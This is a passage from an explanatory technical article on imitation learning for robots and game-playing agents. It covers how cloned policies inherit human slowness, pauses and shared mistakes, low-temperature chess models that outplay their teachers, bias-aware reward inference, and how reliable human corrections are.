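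2. Add small disturbances while recording, and store the action the person intended. This gives the policy small corrections to learn from, but it won't cure a wrong cue. The driving recordings in de Haan and colleagues' example already included disturbances, and the policy that saw the car's past path still drove worse.

3. Record recoveries on purpose by starting with the cup already on its side. Fifty such recordings give fifty recoveries, while an expert who drops the cup in 1% of attempts would need about 5,000 ordinary ones. Sometimes the policy can already recover and only needs a prompt. In *VLA-Corrector* (2026), detecting trouble and giving the policy a recovery instruction raised success in simulation from 70.9% to 82.6%, or to 80.2% when a learned detector replaced one with access to the simulator's data.

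4. Let the robot ask for help when it is uncertain, which requires a person to be on hand. A single policy with a wrong cue may be confidently wrong and never ask. Disagreement between policies that use different inputs, as in de Haan and colleagues' method, is a better trigger.

5. Widen practice in simulation. This is the most expensive repair if the team has to build the simulator, and one of the cheapest if it already has one. Tang and colleagues' model completed 60% of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot absent from its training, compared with none before its practice in simulation. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. After the practice, someone should also search deliberately for situations that defeat the policy, and search again after each repair.

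## When the agent inherits human habits and errors

Even when demonstrations cover every situation, they show how particular people acted with particular equipment. Cloning copies habits along with skills, so a policy learns the hesitation before a grasp as well as the grasp. It can inherit a limit on how well it performs, along with its demonstrators' slowness and pauses, their personal styles, and the mistakes most of them make.

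*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved a simple version of the limit on performance. If several experts contribute equally to the data in every situation, and a policy reproduces the mixture of their choices exactly, its expected reward is the average of theirs. For example, if three players find the best move 50%, 60% and 90% of the time, the policy finds it 67% of the time and can't match the best player. Real policies also copy imperfectly. In all 42 Atari games that Hester and colleagues tested, the cloned policy scored below the human player.

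### Slowness and pauses

*The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared robomimic's two most experienced operators with its two least experienced. On the task of fitting a nut over a rod, the less experienced pair's demonstrations lasted 1.93 times as long. In attempts that needed only one grasp, policies trained on those demonstrations took 1.95 times as long to get from the grasp to the goal. With the usual limit of 25 seconds, these policies succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 55% for policies trained on the experienced pair. With 100 seconds, the figures were 52% and 57%, so slowness explained most of the original gap. Extra time helped much less on a can-moving task, where policies trained on the less experienced pair had other faults too.

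Equipment can slow down everyone who uses it. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) attributes slow robot demonstrations to teleoperators putting precision ahead of speed. Training on only the fastest recordings does little to solve this. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried it on a large teleoperated collection. The fastest recordings were 1.5 times as fast as average, but a policy trained on them ran only 1.07 times faster.

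Moon and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how fast quicker demonstrators would move along a given path, then used it to retime the slower recordings without changing their paths. A real robot trained this way stacked three cups in 3.50 seconds instead of 6.02 and succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts. A policy trained only on the fastest quarter of the recordings succeeded in 9 of 30. The robot also needed a controller that slows down when its motors reach their limits. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) more simply speeds up movements through the air and leaves precise ones, such as grasps, unchanged.

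Pauses are harder to remove. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) trained policies on human demonstrations of nine simulated two-armed tasks. In 84.9% of failed attempts, the robot got stuck almost motionless at some point. Removing small movements from the data and executing longer action chunks cut this to 3.5%, but often lowered the success rate. The team attributed this to people making their smallest movements where a task needs the most precision. Detecting a stall and moving the arms part of the way back towards their starting position worked better, raising success by 4.4 percentage points on average.

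Robots can also pause without having learned it from people. A physical three-fingered robot hand stalled in 90% of its failures at inserting a connector, even though it had learned from a trained agent's recordings, which contained no pauses. The likely cause was the difference between simulation and the real world.

### Individual and shared mistakes

Demonstrations from two skilled people can produce a worse policy than demonstrations from one if the two work differently. With 40 demonstrations of the nut task, Guo and colleagues found that policies trained on one experienced operator had about 1.8 times the odds of success of those trained on both. Mixing skill levels also reduced success. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds per attempt, policies trained on an equal mixture from the experienced and inexperienced pairs succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for the inexperienced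 pair alone. A small mixed dataset probably contains too few examples of each style.

With enough data, differences between people can help an agent avoid their mistakes. Suppose half of all players find the best move in a chess position and the rest split evenly among five others, so that each of those is chosen 10% of the time. A policy that samples moves at these rates does as well as the typical player, while one that always chooses the most common move is right every time.

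Suppose 60% of players make the same mistake and 40% find the best move. An agent that always chooses the most common move will repeat the mistake every time, which is worse than picking one of the players' moves at random and finding the best move 40% of the time. Data from more players would not fix this, because the mistake would still be the most common move.

Developers can adjust a policy between these two ways of choosing with a setting called *temperature*, τ. They raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results so they add up to 1. At τ = 0.5, the best move in the first position rises from 50% to 83%, while the shared mistake in the second rises from 60% to 69%. As τ approaches zero, both approach 100%.

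In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a favourable case, in which simulated experts each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and got the rest wrong at random. A language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because about 20 experts agreed on each true answer while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions. Even then, a model can outperform every individual if people contribute mostly on subjects they know. A robotics team could encourage this by having each operator record the tasks they do best.

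Even expert Go players probably share some habits, since AlphaGo Zero came to prefer corner sequences that professionals didn't play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes models that predict human errors in chess. Such predictions would be impossible if players erred purely at random, but they may reflect positions that everyone finds difficult rather than one wrong move that everyone plays.

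### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether low temperature can make a chess model play better than all the players it learned from. They trained networks with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, limiting each network's training data to players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The networks learned to continue a text record of the moves, without being given the board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish across three difficulty levels.

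At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. For the first model, that is about 500 points above its highest-rated training players, a lead that corresponds to an expected score of about 95%. The advantage disappeared at higher temperatures, as expected from the proof about mixtures. For the model with the lowest cap, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This pattern is consistent with low temperature mainly removing occasional blunders.

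The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data was too uniform. A player rated 1,000 may resemble a 1,500 player who makes extra random errors, but the difference between 1,500 and 2,000 players is not just random errors. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, players' choices did become less varied as the rating cap rose.

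That measurement mostly covers openings and endgames, and the chess experiment didn't vary diversity separately from skill. Both successful models also stopped at a rating of about 1,500, which may simply be near the limit for a network of this size that isn't given the board position. The experiment shows that a model can outplay the players it imitates by removing their errors. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it gives no evidence that the model can find ideas those players could not.

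### When the learner mistakes errors for preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning can mistake a person's habits and errors for goals because it usually assumes that people act nearly rationally. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes rationality might infer that the student prefers to lose sleep and finish late, rather than that they misjudged the time. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a similar problem when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. If a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they couldn't properly assess the cheaper one, the robot may conclude that they like flashy packaging.

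A learner can't separate a person's goals from their mistakes just by seeing more demonstrations, because for any reward function, some way of planning would produce exactly the observed behaviour. For example, a person who pursues a reward competently behaves just like one who pursues its opposite and always chooses the worst action. The learner therefore needs some assumption about how people plan.

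Shah and colleagues tested whether it could learn this from data. They simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds, some of whom were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or tempted by nearby rewards. Each type had a consistent version and a noisy one that sometimes chose worse actions. The learner inferred the demonstrators' rewards, and the team measured how much of the maximum true reward an agent would earn by pursuing them:

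| Assumption about the demonstrator | Consistent | Noisy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Favours better actions but makes random errors | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned from other tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Plans perfectly, using exact calculation | 96% | 48% | 72% |

The first four rows use a neural network to approximate planning. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy hurts performance more than learning the biases helps. The last row supports this for consistent demonstrators, but with noisy ones, exact planning under a wrong assumption did much worse than learning. When no rewards were known, the learner also had to start by assuming near-perfect planning; otherwise it recovered only 2.6% of the possible reward.

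These were simulated people, each with one simple bias that stayed the same across thousands of tasks. In later theoretical work, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and their colleagues showed that a small, carefully chosen bias can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the person.

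A bias can even make a person's goals clearer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of the rewards nearby, so their behaviour doesn't show which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The learner can infer this preference only if it correctly models the person as an optimist.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids modelling how people plan. It trains a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where both are known. The method came close to the maximum score on Shah and colleagues' grids. In a simulated robot task, it inferred where an object should go from gestures that only reached towards the place. An agent trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one given the true reward.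 But this took 1,280 training tasks with known rewards, and the demonstrators were computer programs. The method also assumes that new demonstrators will behave like those in the training data, so it may misread someone with different habits.

### Ranking, weighting and loosening the copy

If somebody can say which demonstrations are better, a learner can try to go beyond the best of them. It gives each attempt a total reward R and adjusts the rewards to make the observed rankings probable under

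p(A ranks above B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)].

Suppose three recordings show people stacking two, three and four blocks, ranked in that order. A reward of 1 per block fits the ranking, and an agent pursuing it would try for five. But taller stacks take longer to build, so a reward for elapsed time fits just as well and would make the agent work slowly. Rankings also contain no information about a fault that appears in every recording.

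Schwarzer and colleagues describe a method by Brown, Goo and Niekum that produces the ranking automatically by adding noise to generated attempts and ranking the noisier ones lower. The learned reward then penalises noise. This should help with random errors, but there is little reason to expect it to remove a shared mistake, which isn't noise.

Weighting demonstrations by their outcome can expose a common mistake. Suppose 60% of players make the mistake and win 30% of their games, while the other 40% find the best move and win 60%. Then 18% of all games are wins that include the mistake, and 24% are wins that include the best move. In a dataset of wins alone, the best move appears in 57% of games. But the players who find it may be stronger in general, in which case their other habits also gain weight, whether or not those habits help.

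Weakening the KL penalty during practice can have a similar effect. If winning is worth 1, the best move's advantage here is 0.3 higher than the mistake's. With a penalty strength β of 1, the ideal policy chooses the best move 47% of the time, so the mistake is still more likely. At β = 0.1, that rises to 93%. A developer could start with a strong penalty to preserve human skills and reduce it as the agent gets better at judging actions.

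The evidence is mixed on when to let an agent depart from the policy it cloned from people. OpenAI's Minecraft agent did much worse when practice began without a penalty for departing from that policy. However, *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) found that switching off the cloning objective prevented a collapse when the original demonstrations were no longer available. Without those demonstrations, continued cloning made the agent copy its own recent behaviour, which overwrote what it had learned from people. Switching the objective off kept the cloned policy frozen, and practice worked about as well as when the demonstrations were kept. Neither experiment compared gradually reducing a penalty with keeping it fixed.

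### What reinforcement learning removes and keeps

Practice can remove a habit that lowers the reward if the policy sometimes acts differently. In the π*0.6 experiments, practice made the robot fold laundry faster and almost eliminated the collar fault. Amin and colleagues say human corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed, so a reward for speed matters more.

Other methods deliberately preserve most of what the policy copied. *SpeedTuning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning only to choose how fast the robot carries out each action chunk. This made policies more than 2.4 times as fast, but the robot still follows the copied path. Dodeja and colleagues let the agent choose movements completely unlike those of the cloned policy, though their imitation loss still pulls it back towards the demonstrators' habits.

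Training an agent on its own successes may not remove a habit, because a successful attempt can still contain it. Chen and colleagues added the successes from 5,000 practice attempts per task to their training data. Interrupting stalls still raised the new policy's success rate by about 4.4 percentage points, as much as before, so practice had not eliminated the stalling. When they also trained the policy to avoid actions that had led to stalls, success rose by a further 3 points on average. A team that wants to remove a habit should therefore measure it, for example by counting pauses before and after practice, and penalize it in the reward.

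### Whether human corrections are good actions

Many methods treat a human takeover as a demonstration of the right action. RECAP does too, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that takeovers disrupt the robot's work and that even experts' corrections vary in quality.

*Q-OIL* (2026) tested the assumption that human corrections improve on the robot's actions. Eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated robot on three robomimic tasks, producing about 2,000 recorded attempts. The researchers estimated the value of each action, assuming the best possible actions afterwards. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. By this measure, a method that labels every correction as an improvement would be wrong at least 30% of the time.

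The takeovers may have been more useful than these figures suggest. People tended to intervene when the robot had stalled, and a stalled robot won't follow its next action with the best possible ones, so a clumsy rescue can be better than leaving it alone. But the individual movements in a rescue are poor examples to copy exactly. *Q-OIL* uses them as soft guidance, and *ROVE* (2026) treats corrections of humanoid robots as mixed in quality. Taking over a complex robotic hand can also cause sudden jumps if the operator's hand position doesn't match the robot's.

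### When human habits are useful

Some agents need to reproduce human errors. The chess model Maia, introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, aims to play the move a person of a given skill level would play, even if it is a mistake. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) explains that Maia learned from human games on Lichess and chooses moves without searching ahead. Separate versions cover rating ranges such as 1,100 to 1,200 and 1,900 to 2,000. A practice partner like Maia can make the mistakes a learner is likely to face from human opponents. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that such a partner should draw moves from its predicted probabilities, since always choosing the most likely move would remove many of the errors that make the partner realistic.

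Human habits also help an agent work with people, as in Diplomacy. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that agents trained by self-play do poorly with human partners, especially in cooperative tasks. A penalty for departing from human behaviour can make an agent less surprising to its partners, but it can't rule out surprises, for the reasons Cohen and colleagues give.

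An agent can take account of a human habit without copying it. Diplodocus, for example, predicted human moves without always imitating them. Similarly, a robot handing over a cup could predict that a person will hesitate before taking it, without hesitating itself.
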